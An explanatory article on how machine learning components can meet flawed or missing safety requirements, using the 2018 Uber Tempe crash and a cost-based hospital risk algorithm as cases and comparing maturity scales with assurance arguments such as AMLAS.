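# Exposing wrong or incomplete safety requirements for machine learning components

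## How can a learned component meet its requirements and still be unsafe?

In a larger system, a learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car and the model that ranks patients for extra care in a hospital network. Because such systems can hurt people, engineers set safety requirements, which state what a system or component must or must not do for the risk to be acceptable. Developers test the component against its requirements before release, and a pass gives them some reason to rely on it.

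If a requirement is wrong, or if the system needed one that nobody thought of, the component can pass every test and still cause harm. More training data or a larger model will not help, because both only make the component better at meeting the same flawed requirements. This problem is older than machine learning, but it is harder to notice in learned components because much of what developers ask of them never appears in a requirements document.

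### From hazard to metric

Engineers derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from highway driving. A car has a camera, a learned model that finds the lane markings, and a controller that steers the car along the middle of its lane. The hazard is that the car leaves its lane or hits something. The resulting system requirement is that the car must stay inside the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

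The part of the car that interprets the camera images then gets a component requirement that its error in estimating the car's sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. Nobody can train a model on that requirement, so a further step turns it into model requirements. For example, the detector must find more than 91.0% of the markings present (its recall), and more than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real (its precision). The data and the metric come last. A tester measures recall and precision on a set of images, using labels that define which markings are present.

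These steps form the requirement chain, which runs from hazard to system requirement, component requirement, model requirement, and then data and metric. The chain holds only within the operational design domain, which is the stated set of places, weather, users and situations the system is designed for.

Verification is the check that a component meets its requirements. For the lane detector, a tester runs the model on labelled images and compares its recall with 91.0%. Requirement validation is the check that the requirements are the right ones, so that meeting them makes the system safe. Would a detector with a recall of 91.0% really keep the car in its lane? No quantity of test images settles that, because the answer also depends on the steering, the width of the road and how the errors bunch together in time. (Machine learning developers use "validation" for something else, the tuning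 of a model on held-out data.)

Verification is particularly weak at finding errors of omission. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, NASA engineer Lorraine Prokop asks how engineers can discover an error caused by missing code in ordinary flight software if they test only against the requirements or only the code that exists. Prokop recommends tests outside normal conditions and random inputs as a partial remedy. Learned components have the same problem, because their test sets will usually lack the situations that nobody thought to include in the requirements.

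### Specifications that nobody wrote down

Developers specify a model when they train it, even if they write no requirements. Each training example pairs an input x with a label y, the answer that the model f should give for x. The developer chooses a training objective, typically a loss ℓ that measures how bad each wrong answer is. An algorithm then adjusts f to minimize the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the training examples. Afterwards, the developer evaluates f on new examples with a test metric and compares the result with a threshold.

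Each of these choices sets a requirement that a requirements engineer would otherwise have to write down. The labels determine what counts as correct, the loss determines how much worse one mistake is than another, the test data determine where the component has to work, and the threshold determines how often it may fail. "Specification" here therefore means everything that determines what the component is trained and tested to do, including written requirements, labels, the training objective, metrics and thresholds.

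An unwritten specification can contradict what everyone on a project believes. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may pose a negligible risk, while missing one in the car's path could be catastrophic. Developers who choose a loss function that penalises both misses equally have specified, perhaps without ever discussing it, that the two matter equally.

Labels can record the wrong quantity, and this is hard to detect from inside a project. Suppose safety depends on a quantity y, but the available records contain only a related quantity z. Given enough data and flexibility, a model that minimises squared error on z will approach the average of z for each input. Where that differs from the average of y, the model is wrong, and more data will not shrink the gap. If the test labels are also values of z, the model can score well despite this error.

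### Four kinds of requirement error

The simplest case is a missing requirement. In 2007, the F-22 fighter's software failed at the international date line on the aircraft's first deployment. Prokop wonders whether someone should have written a requirement that calculations "shall consider crossing the international date line", or whether tests that copied a real flight would have found the fault more easily. She leans towards the tests because requirements in practice are far less detailed than that.

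A requirement has the wrong target when it concerns the wrong quantity, so a component can meet it and still be unsafe. *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a low-pressure alarm meant to warn that a firefighting water supply had failed. Someone isolated the supply by mistake, but the trapped water kept up the pressure in the line, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm could detect low pressure, but its designers wanted to know whether water was available.

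A correct requirement can also be turned into a metric or threshold that doesn't capture it. The lane detector, for example, has a limit of 143 consecutive frames. Suppose a tester runs it on 2,000 frames and it gets 200 of them badly wrong. The tester will report 90% accuracy however those errors are distributed. If they are spread out, one in every ten frames, the detector never comes near the limit, but if they fall in one unbroken run, it breaks the limit and the car may leave its lane.

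The fourth kind is a requirement that assumes too narrow a range of operating conditions. The lane-centring example assumes lanes 3.7 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, which leaves 0.95 metres on either side of a centred car, so a position error of 0.66 metres is tolerable. If the car enters roadworks with temporary lanes of, say, 3.0 metres, the margin shrinks to 0.6 metres, and a car that is off centre by the permitted 0.66 metres is over the line. Tests on 3.7-metre lanes would not reveal this problem, because the requirement is right for those lanes.

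Real cases seldom fall under just one heading. The first case below combined a missing requirement with several other faults, while the second is an unusually clear-cut example of a wrong target.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a point with no crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

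Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The failure was in how the system predicted a detected object's path. It first classified the object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then gave most classes a goal. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It predicted the path from the goal and the object's earlier positions.

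Three design decisions mattered that night. The system assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and started over. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical study behind the investigation, reconstructs the sequence of events from the car's data.

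| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
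| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classed her as a pedestrian before the car hit her at 39 mph. According to the technical study, "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". When the system detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only braking harder than its limit of 7 m/s² (0.71 g) would have prevented the collision. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such a situation, because the company was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. If braking within the limit still could not prevent a crash after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake fully to soften the impact.

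Apart from the classification, all of this behaviour followed the specification. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The classification errors were serious, but their severity depended on the design of the rest of the system. A tester who scored the classifier frame by frame would have counted each switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle" as one wrong answer replacing another. In this car, each switch also made the system discard its record of the woman's movement across the road. A requirement that an object's class stay stable over time would have made sense here, but only someone who knew how the path prediction worked could have written it.

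The missing requirement was only one cause of the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The final report also gives a more careful account of what the software could do than the technical study does. A pedestrian outside a crosswalk might still have been assigned a crossing path based on her measured speed if the system had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. The failure therefore required both the misclassification and the gap in the design.

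Uber's driving record before the crash revealed little of this problem and made the system look cautious. Its vehicles had covered that route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, the fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into an Uber vehicle. The Uber vehicle struck something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. But operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered jaywalkers. Uber therefore knew about jaywalkers and had prepared its operators for them, but had not made handling them a requirement for the software.

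After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and no longer suppressed braking. Uber then replayed the sensor data through the newer software. By Uber's account to the NTSB, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This is strong evidence that the hardware was adequate, but the replay does not show which requirement was missing, because the new version included all of these changes and others.

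### Cost in place of illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with access to its scores, inputs and training objective and to the patients' later health. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctor for consideration.

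The algorithm was meant to find sick people, but its label was total medical expenditure in the following year. This label seems reasonable on its face, since sicker patients cost more on average and insurers record costs carefully. But Black patients in the sample generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to differences in how doctors and patients interact. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick White one, even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input.

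The researchers' test for bias shows how completely the result depends on the target. Let R be the risk score and Y the outcome that matters. The algorithm is unbiased between White patients (W) and Black patients (B) if

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

that is, if patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whichever group they belong to. With cost as Y, the algorithm roughly passes. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. With illness as Y, it fails badly. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The scores were the same in both tests.

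Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic identification. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. People usually quote this figure, but it describes an ideal case because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which is not available to any algorithm in advance.

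A second experiment comes closer to what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the label. Among the patients with the highest predicted risk, 14.1% were Black when the model was trained on total cost, 21.0% when it was trained on avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was trained on the number of active chronic conditions. The models performed similarly by conventional measures. The largest difference the researchers found was in the share of all costs that the highest-ranked patients accounted for, which was 16.5% for the total-cost model and 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model.

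The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the training method and the other inputs the same. At equal scores, Black patients had an excess of 48,772 active chronic conditions under the original label. The new label reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

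Ordinary verification was unlikely to find this mistake. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, so its independent test contained the same mistake as the training. Human review did not make up for it either. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores. Outsiders found the mistake by comparing the scores with something other than the label.

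### How often requirements are at fault in conventional systems

Two detailed cases do not show that wrong requirements are common. Some counts of wrong requirements exist for conventional control systems and software, where people write the rules by hand.

The best-known analysis comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work. It appears in *Out of control* (2003), a guide to failures of industrial control systems, and dates from the first edition of 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 incidents, or about 15. Changes after commissioning caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

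*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) covers a larger sample from spacecraft software, with 87 safety-related errors from the Voyager probes and 122 from Galileo. Engineers had found all of them during integration and system testing. Lutz traced each program fault to the human error that caused it, and then to the weakness in the development process behind that error. Except for faults at the interfaces between components, the main human error was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of that type, a requirement was missing. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

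The most recent figures come from Prokop, who studied 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. She attributes 40% of the incidents to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements and situations that nobody foresaw. She considers that 16% of the incidents could not reasonably have been foreseen. As she acknowledges, these are judgements in hindsight, and missing code is much easier to identify after an accident.

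In all three counts, requirements are a leading source of dangerous failures. HSE chose incidents to teach lessons about prevention, Lutz counted errors that testing had caught, and Prokop collected whatever her teams could document. None of the three measured how many systems worked safely despite faulty requirements, so the counts don't show how often faulty requirements lead to dangerous failures.

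There are further reasons not to apply the percentages to learned components. HSE could separate "specification" from "design and implementation" because one person wrote down what the system should do and another built it. In a learned component, the training data serve partly as specification and partly as implementation. The cost label in the hospital algorithm could reasonably be classed as a faulty specification or as a faulty implementation of a sound intention to find sick people, and the percentages would change with the classification. Learned components also make errors on individual inputs even when the requirement is right, a type of failure with no close counterpart in hand-written rules. These errors could lower the share of failures due to requirements, while unwritten specifications could raise it, and nobody seems to have counted.

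One reason may be that there has been little to check the component against. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) surveyed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found little work that systematically derives safety requirements for learned components and links them to the requirements of the whole system. Even in conventional engineering, engineers continue to discover requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft after deployment, as Lutz and Mikulski (2004) observe in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*.

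### Two ways of assessing a learned component

A maturity scale is a table of graded levels used to score how thoroughly a team built, tested and documented a model. Each row covers one aspect of the work, such as data quality or the extent of testing, and each level describes what a team must have done to reach it. An assessor compares the evidence with these descriptions and assigns a level in every row. Maturity scales have long been used outside machine learning. For example, Sandia National Laboratories grades computer simulations with the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM). The scales are attractive because different teams can apply the same table to different models and see where the work is insufficient.

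An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence that a system is safe in stated conditions. Engineers start with the hazards. Their top claim might be that a car will not leave its lane on a highway, and they break it down into smaller claims about the steering, the camera and the lane detector, until each one rests on evidence such as a test result. The complete document is called a safety case. For learned components, the University of York has published a six-stage method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Engineers who use it have to explain why meeting a particular requirement makes the system safe, and a reviewer can dispute that explanation.

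In principle, this favours the assurance argument for finding wrong requirements. But a team can write a persuasive argument around a hazard list that omits jaywalkers, and a good assessor using a maturity scale might ask where the cost label came from. It is still an open question which approach more reliably reveals a wrong specification before the system harms anyone.

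## What do maturity scales ask about requirements?

PCMM, Sandia's scale for computer simulations, is a useful place to start, because its designers considered requirements at length and decided to leave them out. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, wrote it for simulations that solve partial differential equations. Engineers rely on such simulations for systems they can't fully test, such as nuclear weapons and underground stores of nuclear waste. Some of them judged a simulation by how detailed its physics was, or by the reputation of the scientist who ran it. Oberkampf and colleagues wanted a record of all the work behind a prediction, and divided that work into six elements:

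- Representation and geometric fidelity, or how much of the real system's shape and detail the model keeps.
- Physics and material model fidelity, or how far the model rests on physics rather than on fitting to data.
- Code verification, which covers software errors and faulty algorithms.
- Solution verification, which covers numerical errors and human mistakes in running the simulation.
- Model validation, or how carefully the team compared its results with experiments.
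- Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis, or how thoroughly the team traced the effects of uncertain inputs.

An assessor rates each element from 0 to 3. At level 0 the team relies on judgement, and at level 3 it has assessed the element formally and independent reviewers have checked the work. For model validation, a level 0 team has made few or no comparisons with measurements. At level 1 it has measured accuracy, but for outputs that don't bear directly on the application. At level 2 it has measured accuracy for some key outputs, and at level 3 for all the important ones, in conditions directly relevant to the application.

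The elements are not fully independent. Agreement with an experiment means little if the code may be wrong, so the levels for validation and uncertainty can be at most two above the lower of the two verification levels. The assessment gives six scores, such as 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. Oberkampf and colleagues advise against averaging them, which they compare to calculating a chain's strength by averaging the strengths of its links. Managers who insist on a summary should get the minimum, average and maximum, which here are 0, 0.8 and 2.

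### Why PCMM leaves out requirements

An accuracy requirement for a simulation sets the largest error allowed in a given output, over all the conditions in which people will use the model. A PCMM assessor grades how well the team measured that error, but not whether it is small enough. Oberkampf and colleagues accept that whether it is small enough may be the decision maker's most important question, and give two reasons for excluding it. They regard whether a result is accurate enough as a decision for the project or the designers, separate from the model's capability. They also found that accuracy requirements keep changing. These requirements depend on how much risk the decision maker will accept, trade-offs between subsystems, the consequences if a part fails, and the time and money available.

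There are good reasons to keep the score separate from the requirement. If the score depended on the requirement, a manager could raise it by relaxing the requirement, and two teams that had done identical work would get different scores because their customers wanted different things. The separation also keeps teams from being penalized for finding problems. Oberkampf and colleagues imagine a team that has ignored uncertainty and then discovers, by running more simulations, that variation in the strength of welded joints has a large effect on its results. The team's uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1, although its predictions are no more accurate. If the score also measured whether the model was good enough, the same discovery could have lowered it, which would have given the team a reason not to run the extra simulations.

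PCMM's developers also rejected a scale with levels based on risk. Identifying what could go wrong in a complex system, and estimating how likely and how bad it would be, requires a large and expensive analysis of its own. Tolerance for risk also varies between decision makers, and any judgement of acceptable risk would bring requirements back into the score. PCMM therefore deliberately excludes hazard analysis.

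After the assessment, the project sets requirements, but only for maturity. It decides what level it needs in each element and compares this with the scores. In an example from Oberkampf and colleagues, the project needs level 3 in uncertainty quantification and level 2 in solution verification, but the team scores 0 in both. They report that customers find it difficult to say what they need, and that asking them starts useful conversations. A customer might mention a wrong accuracy requirement in such a conversation, but the comparison only shows whether the team has been rigorous enough.

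This arrangement suits a simulation better than a learned component. When a simulation calculates the stress in a beam, physics defines stress, and the engineers can decide separately how much is too much. Part of a learned component's specification is built into it through the labels and the training objective. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have reached level 3 for validation with excellent evidence that it predicted cost. An alert assessor might have objected that cost was not the "important" output, or that the tests were not "directly relevant" to finding sick people. The level 3 wording allows that objection, but PCMM has no procedure for deciding which outputs are important.

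Sandia's later maturity model partly addresses the customer's side of the problem by grading whether the specification is complete, although a complete specification can still name the wrong quantity. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) lists "Customer Specification Completeness" as the first of nine elements. Hills and colleagues revised the model partly because assessments still varied significantly in approach and rigour and seemed to have little impact.

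### Sandia's version for machine learning

Sandia has also begun to adapt PCMM to learned models. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) keeps validation and uncertainty quantification, which carry over most easily. The other elements become data representation, domain awareness, explainability, and code and solution evaluation. Code and solution evaluation is among the hardest to define because verifying a simulation means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and a learned model usually doesn't start from equations.

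Acquesta lists several questions that uncertainty quantification cannot answer, beginning with "Are we solving the right problem?" The list is meant to show that the other elements have to support uncertainty quantification, but none of them is devoted to that question. Domain awareness comes closest because it draws on experts' knowledge of the subject. A doctor who reviewed the hospital algorithm under that heading might have asked why it predicted cost. An assessor reviewing data representation might ask the same question about the labels. In both cases the assessor would have to think of the question unprompted. As in the original PCMM, the application determines how much evidence a team needs, and the assessor takes the purpose of the model as given.

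Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* project has a similar emphasis. The project, guided by PCMM, is meant to assess the quality of predictions learned from scarce or expensive experimental data.

### Technology readiness levels for machine learning

NASA developed technology readiness levels to describe how ready a technology is for use in space. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts them into ten levels, from mathematical ideas at Level 0 to a deployed and monitored system at Level 9. A panel reviews the work at the end of each level and decides whether it may continue. Requirements play a much larger part in this scale than in PCMM.

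At Level 2, where a team tests its idea on simulated or benchmark data, it must write a formal requirements document with steps for verification and validation. Lavin and colleagues define validation as asking whether the team is building the right product, so in principle their method covers requirement validation. At Level 4, the team tries the technology on real data and adds measures that matter to the eventual user. By Level 5, the team must have completed the checks it set at Level 2, and it drafts a new set of product requirements, which the reviewers discuss with stakeholders. At Level 8, just before deployment, a panel representing all stakeholders reviews every technical and product requirement and the evidence for it.

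The Level 2 document establishes that requirements exist, and the Level 8 review checks that the system meets them. Judging whether the requirements are right falls mainly to participants in the Level 5 discussion and members of the Level 8 panel. A panel that included a nurse could well have challenged a requirement to predict cost.

Lavin and colleagues also expect teams to make formal returns to earlier levels, which they call "switchbacks", and the returned part must pass the reviews again. A team may return because it has discovered a technical gap or because a review panel sends it back. Some switchbacks are built into the method, such as those from Level 4 to Level 2 and from Level 9 to Level 4. This is an advantage for finding wrong requirements, since a project that can only move forward has little chance to correct its original requirements.

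Lavin and colleagues' own projects offer some evidence that the reviews uncover requirements. For a system that helps pathologists inspect brain tissue, reviews between Levels 3 and 5 led the team to require interpretable results, measures of uncertainty and a human expert in the loop. Experts in the field also pointed the team to performance measures that differed from the usual machine learning ones. In a related system for finding defects in manufactured metal, the balance between false alarms and missed defects varied between sites. The team added this to its automated tests, but it learned of the variation only after deployment, which shows a limitation for safety. Lavin and colleagues believe that teams without their method often miss such things, but they had no comparison group.

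The method has no hazard analysis. Teams do discuss possible harm and discrimination at Level 4, and they go through an ethics checklist at every review. They also calculate a risk for each requirement:

risk = p(failure) × value,

where value is a whole number from 1 to 10. This calculation starts from the requirements, not from the hazards. Suppose a hospital team has a requirement to predict next year's cost to within a certain error, gives it a value of 9, and estimates a 2% chance of missing it. The risk is 0.18. A requirement that a results page load within two seconds, with a value of 2 and a 30% chance of failure, has a risk of 0.6 and looks more than three times as serious. If failure means not meeting the requirement, then a wrong requirement that the team is sure to meet has a risk of almost zero.

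A missing requirement doesn't appear in the calculation. At Level 7, teams test critical scenarios, which Lavin and colleagues expect the table of risks to highlight. Uber's developers would have had no entry in that table for pedestrians outside a crosswalk unless someone had already thought of that case. Lavin and colleagues compare their method to a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot, and it does depend on the knowledge its users bring to the reviews.

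### The Booking.com score

The travel company Booking.com runs hundreds of machine learning systems, far too many for panels to discuss each one at length. Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe how the company grades them on 25 attributes, which range from accuracy and fairness to readable code. Each attribute has a full requirement, and many also have a minimal one. A system that meets the full requirement has a gap of 0. The gap is 1 if it meets only the minimal requirement and 2 if it meets neither. With N attributes, the quality score is

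Q = 100(1 − sum of gaps / 2N).

The company also gives each system a maturity level from 1 to 5, and each level has its own list of required attributes. One example system in the paper has gaps that add up to 8, so it scores 100(1 − 8/50) = 84. But it is still at level 1 because its code has no unit tests, and level 2 requires tests for at least 20% of the code.

Now take a hypothetical hospital model that predicts cost very accurately, although the hospital wants to find sick patients. Assume that the engineering is faultless, so the attributes for code, documentation, monitoring and so on all have a gap of 0. These are the attributes that bear most directly on what the model must do:

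| Attribute | Full requirement | What it checks | Gap for the cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Beats a simple baseline and has validated input data | Model meets the chosen target | 0 |
| Effectiveness | Succeeds in an A/B test, and again six months later | Model improves the chosen outcome | 0 to 2, depending on the outcome |
| Responsiveness | Meets its speed and capacity requirements | Requirement met | 0 |
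| Availability | Meets its agreed level of service | Requirement met | 0 |
| Fairness | Shows no undesired bias when checked | No bias in the chosen outcome | 0 or 2, depending on the outcome |
| Standards compliance | Meets standards such as those for personal data | Requirement met | 0 |

If the model passes the A/B test and the fairness check, it scores 100 and reaches level 5. A model with the right target but no unit tests would score 96 and stay at level 1.

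In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the new system and others the old one, or none, and compares the results. The test can expose a wrong target because it can measure an outcome other than the label the model was trained on. If the hospital compared emergency admissions or later illness, it might find that the cost model did little good, but comparing spending would probably repeat the mistake. Castelli and colleagues require an experiment but let the team choose the outcome.

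Booking.com ran such tests on old systems that it no longer retrained, comparing them with simple baselines, and in most cases the baseline did no worse. Similar tests on systems without a clear owner led the company to remove dozens that people had believed were useful. These systems had mostly become outdated, so the results are not direct evidence about wrong targets, but they show that a measured outcome can contradict a team's belief in its model.

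A/B tests are much less useful for rare and serious harm. Suppose a car maker tried a new lane detector in 10,000 cars for an hour a day over 180 days, or 1.8 million hours of driving. If the cars left the safe area at ten times the permitted rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the maker could expect 0.18 failures during the test. It would most likely see none, and the test would expose the public to the risk.

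The fairness check has a similar weakness. The real hospital algorithm showed little bias in predicting cost, so a team that tested the model against its own label could report in good faith that it had found no undesired bias. Even a check against illness would miss the wrong target if it harmed all the groups the team compared to the same degree.

If either test found the problem, the maturity level would drop sharply, because full fairness is a condition for level 1 and a successful A/B test is a condition for level 3. A gap of 2 in one attribute lowers the score only from 100 to 96, so a manager who looked only at the score would hardly notice the failure.

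The company designed the process to need little human judgement. A monthly job reads a central register of models and identifies the gaps, and people assess only readability and modularity. This makes it practical to grade hundreds of systems, but nobody has to reconsider the label when the score is calculated. Castelli and colleagues recommend their levels for large organisations without safety-critical applications and suggest that others may want stricter ones. Stricter thresholds for the same 25 attributes would not help the cost model, which already meets them.

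### Automatic grading with RAIL

In *RAIL*, published in August 2026, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez combined three existing frameworks, including the readiness levels of Lavin and colleagues, into a nine-level scale that gives specification its own place. They then built a classifier, also called RAIL, in which several copies of a large language model read a project description and assign the project a level.

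One copy judges how realistic the conditions were in which the project showed that its system works, and proposes a level ℓ from 1 to 9. Six others look for deficiencies, each in a single area. The first area is the specification of the use case and its success criteria, and the rest are access to data, data quality, legality, expert knowledge and the algorithm. Each returns a cap c of 9, 6 or 4, where 9 means no restriction. An ordinary program then computes

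level = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ),

where ρ is 7 for a project in a regulated field that states no certification, and 9 otherwise. A final copy of the model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it. Strong performance in tests therefore can't compensate for a serious deficiency in the specification, as it could in an average.

The specification check mainly tests whether a target exists. A project would be capped if its description showed that it had no concrete learning target, but the hospital algorithm had one. If its developers described it clearly and it was in monitored use, the algorithm could receive a 9. It might be held to 7 for lack of certification, a limit unrelated to the choice of target.

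RAIL also doesn't penalize omissions. If a description doesn't mention an area, the cap for that area is 9. Vasquez and colleagues reasonably chose this rule because a short description may leave out work the team did, and because language models tended to invent deficiencies when they judged everything at once. But when a team has missed a requirement, the description usually doesn't mention it either. For example, a description of Uber's software that never mentioned jaywalkers would not have scored lower for the omission.

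Vasquez and colleagues tried the classifier on ten graduate theses and compared it with a single language model that applied the same scale in one step. The classifier's panel gave an average level of 4.5 and the single model 4.7. They gave the same level to eight theses, and the panel rated the other two one level lower. In one of those two, on detecting tomatoes, the panel's copy assigned to data quality found a statement that the classes in the real validation data were unbalanced, which the single model had missed. This suggests that a model finds more when it is given one narrow question instead of many. There were no expert ratings for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which levels were correct. It also doesn't test whether RAIL can be used to identify a target that is clearly stated but wrong.

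### Putting the problem definition first

A graded assessment can cover how the target was set as well as whether the model meets it. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) makes 16 recommendations for learned models of physical systems, and the first four concern the definition of the problem. A team should state the model's purpose and what the team already knows about the system. It should also specify the conditions in which it will verify, calibrate, validate and use the model, choose the quantities the model must predict, and explain its choice of model structure. The recommendations on testing come after these, and the eighth is to validate the model against requirements specific to its purpose.

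The running example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The team wants to know how much ice the glacier will lose by 2100, which nobody can measure yet. The team can calibrate the model on the speed of the ice at the surface and validate it on recent movement of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. Once the team has written down these three different quantities, anyone can see that accurate surface speeds don't guarantee an accurate forecast of ice loss, and can ask for evidence that connects the two.

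The same exercise would have helped the developers of the hospital algorithm. They would have had to write "illness" or "need for care" as the quantity of interest and "cost" as the quantity in the training data, and then justify the substitution. Jakeman and colleagues also advise teams to fit the loss function to the purpose. Squared error, for example, penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, which may be unsuitable if large events matter most. Following this advice makes at least two parts of the unwritten specification explicit, the target and the loss.

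Jakeman and colleagues follow PCMM in treating trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and they expect a study to mature as it collects evidence and improves its model. But they don't define levels, and they say they want to avoid a rigid checklist. Their recommendations show that the question fits into this kind of practice, but not how an assessor would grade the answer. If a scale had a row for problem definition, a team could easily get credit for having a statement of purpose, whatever it contained. Vasquez and colleagues mention an eleven-level scale that requires teams to frame the problem before they start technical work, so the question would at least come at the right time.

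Jakeman and colleagues let stakeholders judge what is acceptable, and they describe that judgement as subjective. They also restrict trustworthiness to mathematical, physical and computational reliability, and set aside a model's effects on society. That is reasonable for models of glaciers and aircraft parts, but it limits how well the method can find missing safety requirements. Stakeholders who have not thought of a hazard will not ask for a model that can handle it, and none of the 16 recommendations calls for a separate search for hazards.

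## How does an assurance argument put requirements under scrutiny?

AMLAS, York's method for learned components, covers scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment in six stages. The first two deal with requirements. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides an argument pattern for each stage. Each pattern is a diagram of claims, with blanks that a team fills in for its own component and places for the evidence behind each claim, the context in which it holds and the assumptions it rests on.

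### From system requirement to model requirement

In stage 1, the team decides which of the system-level safety requirements from the hazard analysis the learned component has to meet. It writes these without machine learning metrics, so they would be the same for a hand-programmed component. The top claim of the argument is that the component satisfies these requirements in its defined environment.

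In stage 2, the team translates the requirements from stage 1 into model requirements, which developers can use to train and test a model. These must cover both performance and robustness, meaning how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The argument then has two branches. In the first, the team argues that the model meets the model requirements, which is a matter for verification. In the second, the team argues that the model requirements are "a valid development" of those from stage 1. This is a matter for requirement validation, and the team has to argue it even if the test results are perfect.

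It also has to attach justifications for how it translated the requirements and how it validated the result. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and fuller version of the method, explains that the translation needs so much attention because of a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what its explicit requirements capture. The gap widens when a machine takes over a judgement that a person used to make, because the person understood a great deal that nobody wrote down. The team must therefore record any stage 1 requirement that the model requirements capture only in part, so that someone can deal with the rest elsewhere in the system.

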